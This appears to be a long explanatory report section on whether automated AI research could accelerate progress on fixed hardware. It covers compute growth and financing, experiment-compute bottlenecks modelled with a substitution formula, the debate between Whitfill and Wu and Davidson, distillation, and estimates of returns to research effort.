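Epoch AI bases its case for a slowdown on the risk to investors and the time construction takes. Nobody knows in advance what a much larger system will earn, so investors prefer to pay for one step, see how the product sells and then decide on the next. AI companies already face a version of this problem. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), they often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Buying too much cuts into profits, and buying too little leads to usage limits and outages that drive customers to rivals.

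Each larger step also takes longer, because it depends on slower kinds of construction:

| What the company has to do | Size of investment | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
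| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, and the waits add up because each step has to produce results before investors pay for the next. When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Allowing for the longer waits, Epoch AI estimated 2035.

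The slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. SpaceX built a $36 billion site in 16 months, while the table gives two to three years for slightly smaller ones. Epoch AI had allowed for some of this, saying each tenfold increase might plausibly add only four months to the wait. Investors could also wait less if benchmarks became good enough to predict, before a model's release, what it would earn.

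Another reason for the delay is that AI companies have been able to take over chips that others were already using. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the older Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. It got about 300,000 H100s' worth of computing power from Colossus 1 without anyone having to build a new site. Demand like this has probably contributed to a rise of about 30 percent in chip rental prices.

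That source of growth will run out. If the two companies have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples, they will have 40 percent after about two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's total.

For the total itself to grow fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world GDP. Three more doublings would take it to about 8 percent. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

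The loop would slow but not stop if spending on chips stayed flat. Suppose the world's stock of computing power has just tripled in a year, spending then stays constant, each year's chips give 1.3 times as much computing per dollar, and no chips wear out. The stock then grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. With a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the formula gives about a year and a half between tenfold generations instead of one year.

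Money can't always buy more hardware quickly, though. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, and AI to account for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). The agency says that growth is limited by slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and not all of them will be built.

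The AI share of that increase is about 43 gigawatts of constant power, enough to run roughly 35 sites like New Carlisle at full capacity. That is a lot of power for one company but much less for a whole industry. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would already draw more than 10 gigawatts, before cooling and other overheads. If chips keep doing about 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, compute can grow faster than electricity use, but that gain is far below 3.3-fold a year.

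A shortage of a single part can also limit how many chips a company makes. The Chinese chipmaker Huawei is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Huawei's supply is due to improve by 2028, when the lower performance of its chips becomes a larger part of the problem.

### What slower growth would do to AI's abilities

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. They use METR's measure, the length of the tasks that a model can complete half of the time. Their central assumption is that task length grows in proportion to compute:

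*future growth in task length = past growth in task length × (future compute growth / past compute growth)*

The analysis uses data only from OpenAI, because it has the most data on both quantities. It takes OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that growth then continues at the final year's rate.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that task length doubles every seven months while compute doubles twice a year. If compute then doubles only once a year, the formula gives a doubling of task length every 14 months. Going from 12-hour tasks to a working month of 170 hours takes almost four doublings, or 27 months at the old pace and 53 at the new one. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 52 months at the old pace and 103 at the new one, so the delay is about twice as long as for a working month.

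Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also find longer delays for longer tasks, and for a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. Models reach the easier milestones while compute is still growing quickly, but more of the progress toward the harder ones comes after that growth slows.

The result depends on the assumption of proportionality. Under the formula, task length stops growing if compute does, however good the AI researchers are, which rules out any acceleration from software alone. Recent progress also fits the formula poorly. Anthropic reports that task length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, so faster growth in compute is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the speedup. The forecast is probably a better guide to what happens if methods improve only as fast as compute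 allows.

### Revenue that buys more hardware

More capable AI also earns more money, and AI companies spend much of it on hardware. Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current rate scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

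Companies can also borrow against revenue they have not yet earned. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. A company that exists only for this deal is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who have a claim on the machines if the payments stop. Five other projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the data centres.

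Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, but the lenders' terms are a little less encouraging. Broadcom, which ships the TPUs, has promised to cover most of any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt for the machines, and Google has made similar promises about rent on the data centres. Only $4.5 billion, about 9 percent of the total, has no such backing. Lenders charge 8.5 percent interest on that part and 5.75 percent on most of the rest, partly because the unbacked lenders are repaid last. Broadcom and Anthropic both benefit from the AI boom, so a collapse in demand could hurt the borrower and its backer together.

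Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the spending of five large cloud companies on equipment and buildings would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The Information calls capital, not compute, the main bottleneck in the AI build-out. But it presented that claim alongside a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, and such companies have more trouble raising money than Amazon or Google.

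Cunningham and colleagues work out when the revenue loop could speed up AI progress by itself. Suppose that a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on training compute, *T*. The growth of *T* is then proportional to *T*^*p*, where

*p = (elasticity of capability to training compute) × (elasticity of revenue to capability)*

Moravec studied this equation. If 1 percent more training compute raises capability by 0.2 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises revenue by 3 percent, *p* is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Compute then keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate. If *p* is above 1, the percentage rate rises even if nobody finds a better algorithm.

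The revenue loop can also add to the software loop, in which AI systems improve algorithms. In the full condition given by Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1. These are the software loop, the loop in which revenue pays for training compute and data, and the loop in which revenue pays for research compute. Strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would be enough together, though none would be enough alone. These numbers are only examples, because nobody has reliable measurements of the elasticities involved.

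The loop would be weaker for the industry as a whole than Anthropic's figures might suggest. Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in about five months, but some of its new customers probably came from rivals, and some of its new compute certainly did. The industry can't grow by taking customers or chips from itself.

The revenue loop is also slow. Lenders are releasing the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027, more than a year and a half after Anthropic announced its plan. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect them to be slower than the software loop. Revenue from a successful model can pay for a much larger machine, but the company may have trained several more models on its existing hardware by the time that machine is running.

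## Whether experiments run out of compute

AI researchers that take over before a company's next computer arrives have to use the chips the company already has. They could write code and propose ideas in enormous quantities, but most ideas have to be tried on a computer to find out whether they improve a model. Suppose the company has enough chips for 100 trials a week, and its human staff already run that many. If AI researchers propose 10,000 trials a week, 9,900 have to wait. Research then speeds up only if the AI researchers choose better trials, shrink them or learn more from each one.

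This is probably the most serious argument against software-only acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up while the stock of hardware stays fixed.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went to final training runs. The rest includes the training of models that OpenAI never released, so the share spent on experiments was somewhat less than 90 percent.

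The estimate starts from figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. The cost of the final runs is also rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI allows for 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. At the top of all three ranges, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total.

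Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute when they went public. Open projects that publish their chip use show a similar pattern. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports 6.85 million chip-hours for developing the Olmo 3 language models and 1.49 million for their final training runs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, says training runs used roughly 2 million of the project's 9 million chip-hours.

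| Developer or model | What the figure measures | Share used by final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Spending | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Spending | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | 18% |
| Apertus 1.5 | Chip-hours | about 22% |

These figures probably overstate the share of computation done in experiments. Chips sit idle more often during research than during a final training run, because trials crash, need debugging or leave gaps between jobs, while engineers keep the chips in a final run as busy as they can.

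Companies that give a large share of their compute to experiments value them highly, but we can't infer from that share how fast research would go with a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips. That depends on how easily research labour can replace compute.

### The formula behind the bottleneck

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

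*Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

Here *Y* is the pace at which algorithms improve, *K* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. All three are multiples of their present values, so each starts at 1. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters initially. The parameter *ρ* (rho) sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), equals 1/(1 − *ρ*).

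If *ρ* is negative, the scarcer input limits the pace. Suppose *ρ* is −0.5, the two weights are equal and compute stays at 1. A hundred times as much labour turns *L*^*ρ* into 0.1, so the pace is (0.5 + 0.05)^−2, or 3.3 times the present one. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks towards zero, so the pace can't exceed 0.5^−2, or 4 times the present one, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they are. With a *ρ* of −0.2, the limit is 0.5^−5, or 32 times the present pace.

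| *ρ* | *σ* | Pace with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |

The rows barely differ at ten times the labour but differ enormously at 10,000 times, so a company could automate much of its research without finding out which row applies to it.

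The ceiling limits the pace of progress, so AI ability could keep rising after the company reached it. But new ideas get harder to find. Once extra labour stops helping, each further improvement takes more experiments than the last, and progress on fixed hardware starts to slow.

The ceilings also depend on compute's weight, and they drop from 4 and 32 to 2.25 and 7.6 if that weight is two-thirds. Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a company that spends its research money efficiently, an input's weight equals its share of the spending. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Even if all of the remaining $2.9 billion went to researchers, compute made up 59 percent of research spending. With that weight, the ceilings are about 2.9 and 14.

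The function also leaves out the difficulty of dividing research among many workers and recombining the results. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as a separate constraint that could cap progress even with millions of automated researchers.

### Two answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate *σ* from how AI companies split their spending between computing and staff. It uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to staff. If chips can easily replace researchers, a company that keeps its costs down should have responded by using far more chips per researcher; otherwise, the ratio should have changed little.

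In the simplest version of the analysis, *σ* is the percentage rise in research compute per employee for each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That makes *ρ* positive, so labour could replace compute without limit.

But frontier models also grew enormously, and researchers may need trials that grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its frontier model:

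*near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute*

The factor *x* accounts for smaller tests. If a run with a thousandth of the full compute reliably predicts the result, *x* is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of *σ* is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

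The same records can support opposite conclusions. Suppose the price of computing halves while frontier training runs grow tenfold, and a company spends a rising share of its money on compute. Raw compute now costs half as much, but a trial at 1 percent of frontier scale costs five times as much. If raw compute is what matters, the company is moving towards the input that has become cheaper, which means the inputs replace each other. If near-frontier trials are what matter, the company is paying more and more for something it can't do without.

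In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether software-only acceleration is plausible depends on *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, acceleration requires high enough returns to research effort. If *σ* is below 1, it happens only if past improvements make new ones so much easier to find that even a fixed human staff would produce explosive progress. They consider that condition fairly implausible.

The data are weak, however, especially on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for it, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's 2024 spending. But they took training compute from released models, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's other research spending in 2024 was about nine times the cost of its final training runs.

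A constant error of that kind would not matter, because the analysis relies on changes over time. But the ratio can change a lot within a year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship model's final training run shrank. By fixing the ratio, Whitfill and Wu in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments had never changed, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

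The staff counts also mix researchers with salespeople, and many of the wages come from job adverts. However, adding the size of frontier models to the analysis completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This is weak evidence for the version with a bottleneck.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. Forecasters have had to rely on assumptions instead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers. It notes that experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves them to later work.

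### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The disagreement over raw compute and near-frontier trials is about whether small tests predict what happens in large models. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure to what extent many small experiments could replace large ones, because some new algorithms work only at large scale.

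Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that such algorithms may account for most of the progress so far. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that methods for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small transformer, measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy, and compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, made small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Published estimates for improvements they couldn't test bring the total to about 76.

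They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20 million for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. If the trend continued, the advantage would have been about 77-fold at the typical training compute of 2017 and about 350-fold at that of 2023.

The other large gain came from correcting an earlier result. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more text. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase both equally. The 2020 rule was wrong partly because it was based on small models. At those sizes, the two rules perform almost equally well, and the difference appears only in much larger runs. By 2023, the gain from this correction was about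 3.7-fold.

Together, these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. A few smaller changes, such as mixtures of experts, account for the rest.

If some methods are better only at large scale, a search that relies on small models could miss them. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the old one in a small trial, and its relative efficiency doubles with every 16-fold increase in compute. The two designs are equal at 16 times the trial's compute, and the new one is five times as efficient at 10,000 times. A search that tested every idea at a ten-thousandth of full scale would reject the new design.

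Small experiments can also make bad ideas look good. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company can catch such an idea with one medium-sized run, but it never finds out about good ideas it rejected too early. METR's researchers think it's plausible that agents can solve toy training problems without being able to improve the highly tuned algorithms used at the frontier.

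Scale-dependent methods would also yield smaller gains on a fixed stock of hardware. As a company trains larger transformers, their efficiency relative to an LSTM keeps rising even without new inventions. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from buying more chips, and that part would stop when the buying stopped. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, a tiny training run by present standards, algorithms improved about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law.

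The main weakness of this work is that the LSTM experiments stop below 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that few people have tried to tune LSTMs at scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had fitted statistical models to published results and found such scale effects negligible. One of its co-authors, who wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, has since come to think that scale dependence plays an important role, alongside better training data.

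### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) answers the bottleneck argument. Davidson thinks *ρ* in AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would slow the loop only in its late stages.

**Other industries are a poor guide.** Economists' estimates of *ρ* across the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between 2 and 100. For American manufacturing, an estimate of about −0.4 gives a ceiling of nearly 6. Davidson objects that the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two in these studies, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. He adds that the studies don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. Both objections are correct, but only the second is a reason to expect a higher ceiling, since extrapolating so far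 makes the ceiling uncertain in both directions.

Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms eventually invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs, and Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks. But capital also kept growing in the economies Jones had in mind, whereas AI researchers would have to reorganise with the chips they already had.

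**Smarter researchers would choose better experiments.** Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. Eight guesses are weak evidence for that figure, but the effect is surely real. Some of the obvious savings are small, though. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the compute behind a speech model called Moshi. Failed runs used only about a tenth of the development compute, so avoiding all of them would leave room for about 11 percent more experiments.

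Bigger savings have to come from choosing better ideas to test. If one idea in ten works, a researcher who could always pick the right one would need a tenth as many trials. That is a large gain, but it can be made only once, and choosing what to try is the part of research where AI systems still lagged people in late 2026.

**Experiments need less compute as algorithms improve.** When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many trials at a given level of ability on the same chips. Davidson argues that this undermines the bottleneck argument, which assumes that one of the inputs stays fixed. That is true if researchers can keep learning from models of the same ability. If they need trials near frontier scale, the company can't run more of them, because it uses the better algorithm to make its frontier model more capable with the same compute. A trial that uses 1 percent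 of that compute then takes as many chips as before.

Davidson answers that small trials may be enough, and that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken both answers. If much of the measured improvement came from running a few methods at ever larger scale, it could have continued while the number of experiments fell. Davidson's historical point is also about the whole world's compute, whereas a leading company may have kept its own number of large trials steady by buying more chips.

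Small trials can take very little compute. *LinMix* (2026) trained large groups of tiny models to choose the mix of training text for bigger ones. A model with 30 million parameters took 0.2 chip-hours, so 1,024 of them used less compute than a single run of a model with a billion parameters. But in the reported experiments, the tiny models used only about 6,600 chip-hours, while training larger models to check the results used about 25,000. A company might need fewer checks, because a research paper has to compare rival methods. Still, cutting the search's compute to almost nothing would have saved only about a fifth of the total.

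**Progress can come from several sources.** In the formula, the scarcest input can limit overall progress, but Davidson notes that a company can pursue whichever kind of improvement needs the least compute, such as better tools around the model or better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lends this some support, noting that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. But OpenAI's total spending on research compute nearly doubled in 2025, so the improvement may still have depended on more experiments, even if final training runs didn't grow. Better data can also take a lot of compute. Generating synthetic training data for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer, on top of the chip-hours for development and final training.

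Davidson finds it implausible that, with compute fixed, unlimited and maximally intelligent labour could not make progress even ten times as fast. His range for *ρ* depends heavily on this judgement, which he formed by thinking through what such researchers could do and by talking to people in the field. But how far labour can stretch a fixed amount of compute is the point in dispute, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply insist on a low ceiling for the speed-up.

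He also mentions an extreme case in which unlimited AI researchers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads and so need no experimental compute. He doesn't expect this in practice, and it would fail on a fixed stock of hardware because the researchers themselves run on chips. Each chip used to run a researcher is unavailable for experiments.

The two camps' forecasts are closer than their arguments. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. A writer for Epoch AI's newsletter, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about 15 percent for much the same event.

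### Testing it with random budgets

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Random budgets avoid a problem with ordinary company records, where a company may buy more of both inputs because it already expects fast progress. The method is expensive, so they suggest using AI agents as the extra labour. Companies could also use a cheaper method and ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

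Doubling the number of researchers would reveal little about *ρ*, though. With equal weights and fixed compute, it makes progress 1.41 times as fast if *ρ* is 0, 1.40 times if it is −0.2 and 1.37 times if it is −0.5, and no manager could tell these apart. OpenAI's experience in 2026 also reveals little about *ρ*. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Even if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, progress would be between 1.8 and 2.0 times as fast for these three values of *ρ*.

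Much larger changes in compute would make it easier to tell the values of *ρ* apart, and a company could make them cheaply by taking compute away. If a team kept its staff but had only a hundredth of its usual compute, the formula predicts that its progress would fall to 10 percent of normal if *ρ* is 0, to 6 percent if it is −0.2 and to about 3 percent if it is −0.5. The company would still have to check whether the methods found with less compute also worked in large models. That takes runs near frontier scale, which only a handful of companies can afford.

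## Improving the software while the hardware stays the same

A successor doesn't have to be larger than the system that designed it. If a company's training methods become three times as efficient, it can train an equally good model with a third of the compute, or keep using all its chips and get roughly the model that three times as many chips would have produced with the old methods. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measures better methods and more chips on the same scale.

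Companies release some models mainly to make an existing ability cheaper, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and others that can do more, such as GPT-4 (both examples are Eth and Davidson's). Developers usually much prefer models that can do more. If the stock of chips is fixed, every increase in ability has to come from better software, which here includes algorithms, training data and the tools around a model.

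### How fast software improves

The usual estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year applies to pre-training, the main training run. The figure comes largely from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which also found that better methods had mattered less than extra compute over the previous decade. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares estimates from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a study of open models. These imply yearly gains of 2.8-fold to 4-fold.

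Estimates of how quickly software improves are much more uncertain than their agreement suggests. Epoch AI collected estimates for pre-training, and the error ranges ran from 1.1-fold to about 300-fold a year. One common method is to pick a level of ability, list the models that reached it and measure how quickly the compute they needed fell. There are few models to compare, so a single pair can give an implausible answer. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply an improvement of about 240 million-fold a year.

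Other studies fit one statistical model to many systems, but they assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate of software progress up to nine times too high.

Most of the studies also leave out much of the improvement in post-training. Including it, Epoch AI guesses in its newsletter that the whole process becomes about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. One direct comparison gives a lower figure of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

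*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a note from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has the highest figure. It estimates that once some model has reached an ability, the compute needed to match that ability halves every two months.

These differences matter a great deal to a company with no new hardware. A tenfold increase in effective compute takes about two years at 3-fold a year and one year at 10-fold. At 60-fold it would take less than seven months, but that rate depends on catching up with others, which a company at the frontier cannot do.

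Better algorithms alone probably can't explain the higher estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer model's training about a million times as efficient, and their designs aren't different enough to account for that. Better training data and methods whose benefits depend on scale may explain much of the gain, and distillation may explain some of the rest.

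### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher). This saves compute. The toy model with the words "the", "cat" and "sat" had to train on "the cat" eight times before it gave "cat" an 82 percent chance of following "the". A student can copy the finished probabilities for the three words, 9, 82 and 9 percent, in a single step.

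DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. The apparent 33-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT, the teacher. A developer that trains both models uses 103 units of compute instead of 100, and the student is slightly worse than the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but on its own it doesn't give a developer a better model than the best one it already has.

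Distillation could still help AI design its successors. A company could train one large model on its existing chips, distil it into a smaller one, and then use the smaller model to run more AI researchers on the same chips.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's output, helps followers more than leaders. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, smaller companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold by distilling the biggest models. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this illicitly with its models. Distillation probably explains some of the gap between the catch-up rate and the slower estimates, though some studies that tried to exclude distilled models also found very fast progress.

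### The condition for acceleration

Every improvement in software gives AI researchers more capacity, but it also uses up an idea and leaves harder ones. Charles Jones described this with a simple law of idea production, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

*dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the software, *dA/dt* is the speed at which it rises, and *E* is research effort. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

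*growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β*

The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, progress slows by a factor of 1.4 each time the software doubles in quality, unless research effort rises.

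While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. For progress to stay steady, *E^λ* has to grow as fast as *A^β*, which means that software doubles *λ/β* times for each doubling of effort. This ratio is the return to research effort, *r*:

*r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E*

It can be estimated from history. If effort doubles every year and software doubles 1.5 times a year, *r* is 1.5.

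Now let AI systems do all of the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient to run lets those chips hold twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to *A*. Replacing *E* with a constant times *A* gives

*growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)*

where *c* is another constant. If *λ* is larger than *β*, so that *r* is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves, without any new hardware. If *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate, and if *r* is below 1, it slows down.

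Progress can be fast even when it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an *r* of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months. With an *r* of 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The derivation assumes that effort rises in proportion to *A*, which is plausible when better software lets the company run more copies of the same AI researcher. If the company uses the gain to train a more capable model instead, someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues make the same assumption and call it potentially questionable.

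The derivation also assumes that the research is fully automated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research in which people still do some of the tasks. Research capacity then grows either as fast as effective compute or at a rate that depends on how quickly AI systems take over the tasks that only people can do, whichever is slower.

### Estimates of r

Research in general has returns far below 1. For the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a *λ* of 0.75 and a *β* of 2.4, which makes *r* about 0.3. If AI software research had similar returns, each doubling of AI software would take about three times as long as the last, and progress would soon become very slow.

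Software has done better. Eth and Davidson list central estimates from Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a kind of mathematical optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers in each field as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates lay between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest. The 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was the only one entirely above 1. The other two had lower bounds of 0.73 and 0.38.

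The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort, though. Residual connections, a standard part of language models, were heavily inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only language papers misses some of the research that improved these models. The estimates also assume that software improved at a constant rate.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's compute and staff since late 2022. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year while software improved 3-fold, so *r* comes out just under 1.

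A software-only loop does even worse because its compute doesn't grow. If compute has a two-thirds weight in research input, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips raises the effective input by only 26 percent. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts every estimate of *r* by a factor of three, which puts them all below 1. This happens even in the version of the substitution model where compute doesn't cap the pace of progress.

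Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden reach a higher figure in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition and adjust it step by step.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
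| Improvements after the main training run count too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
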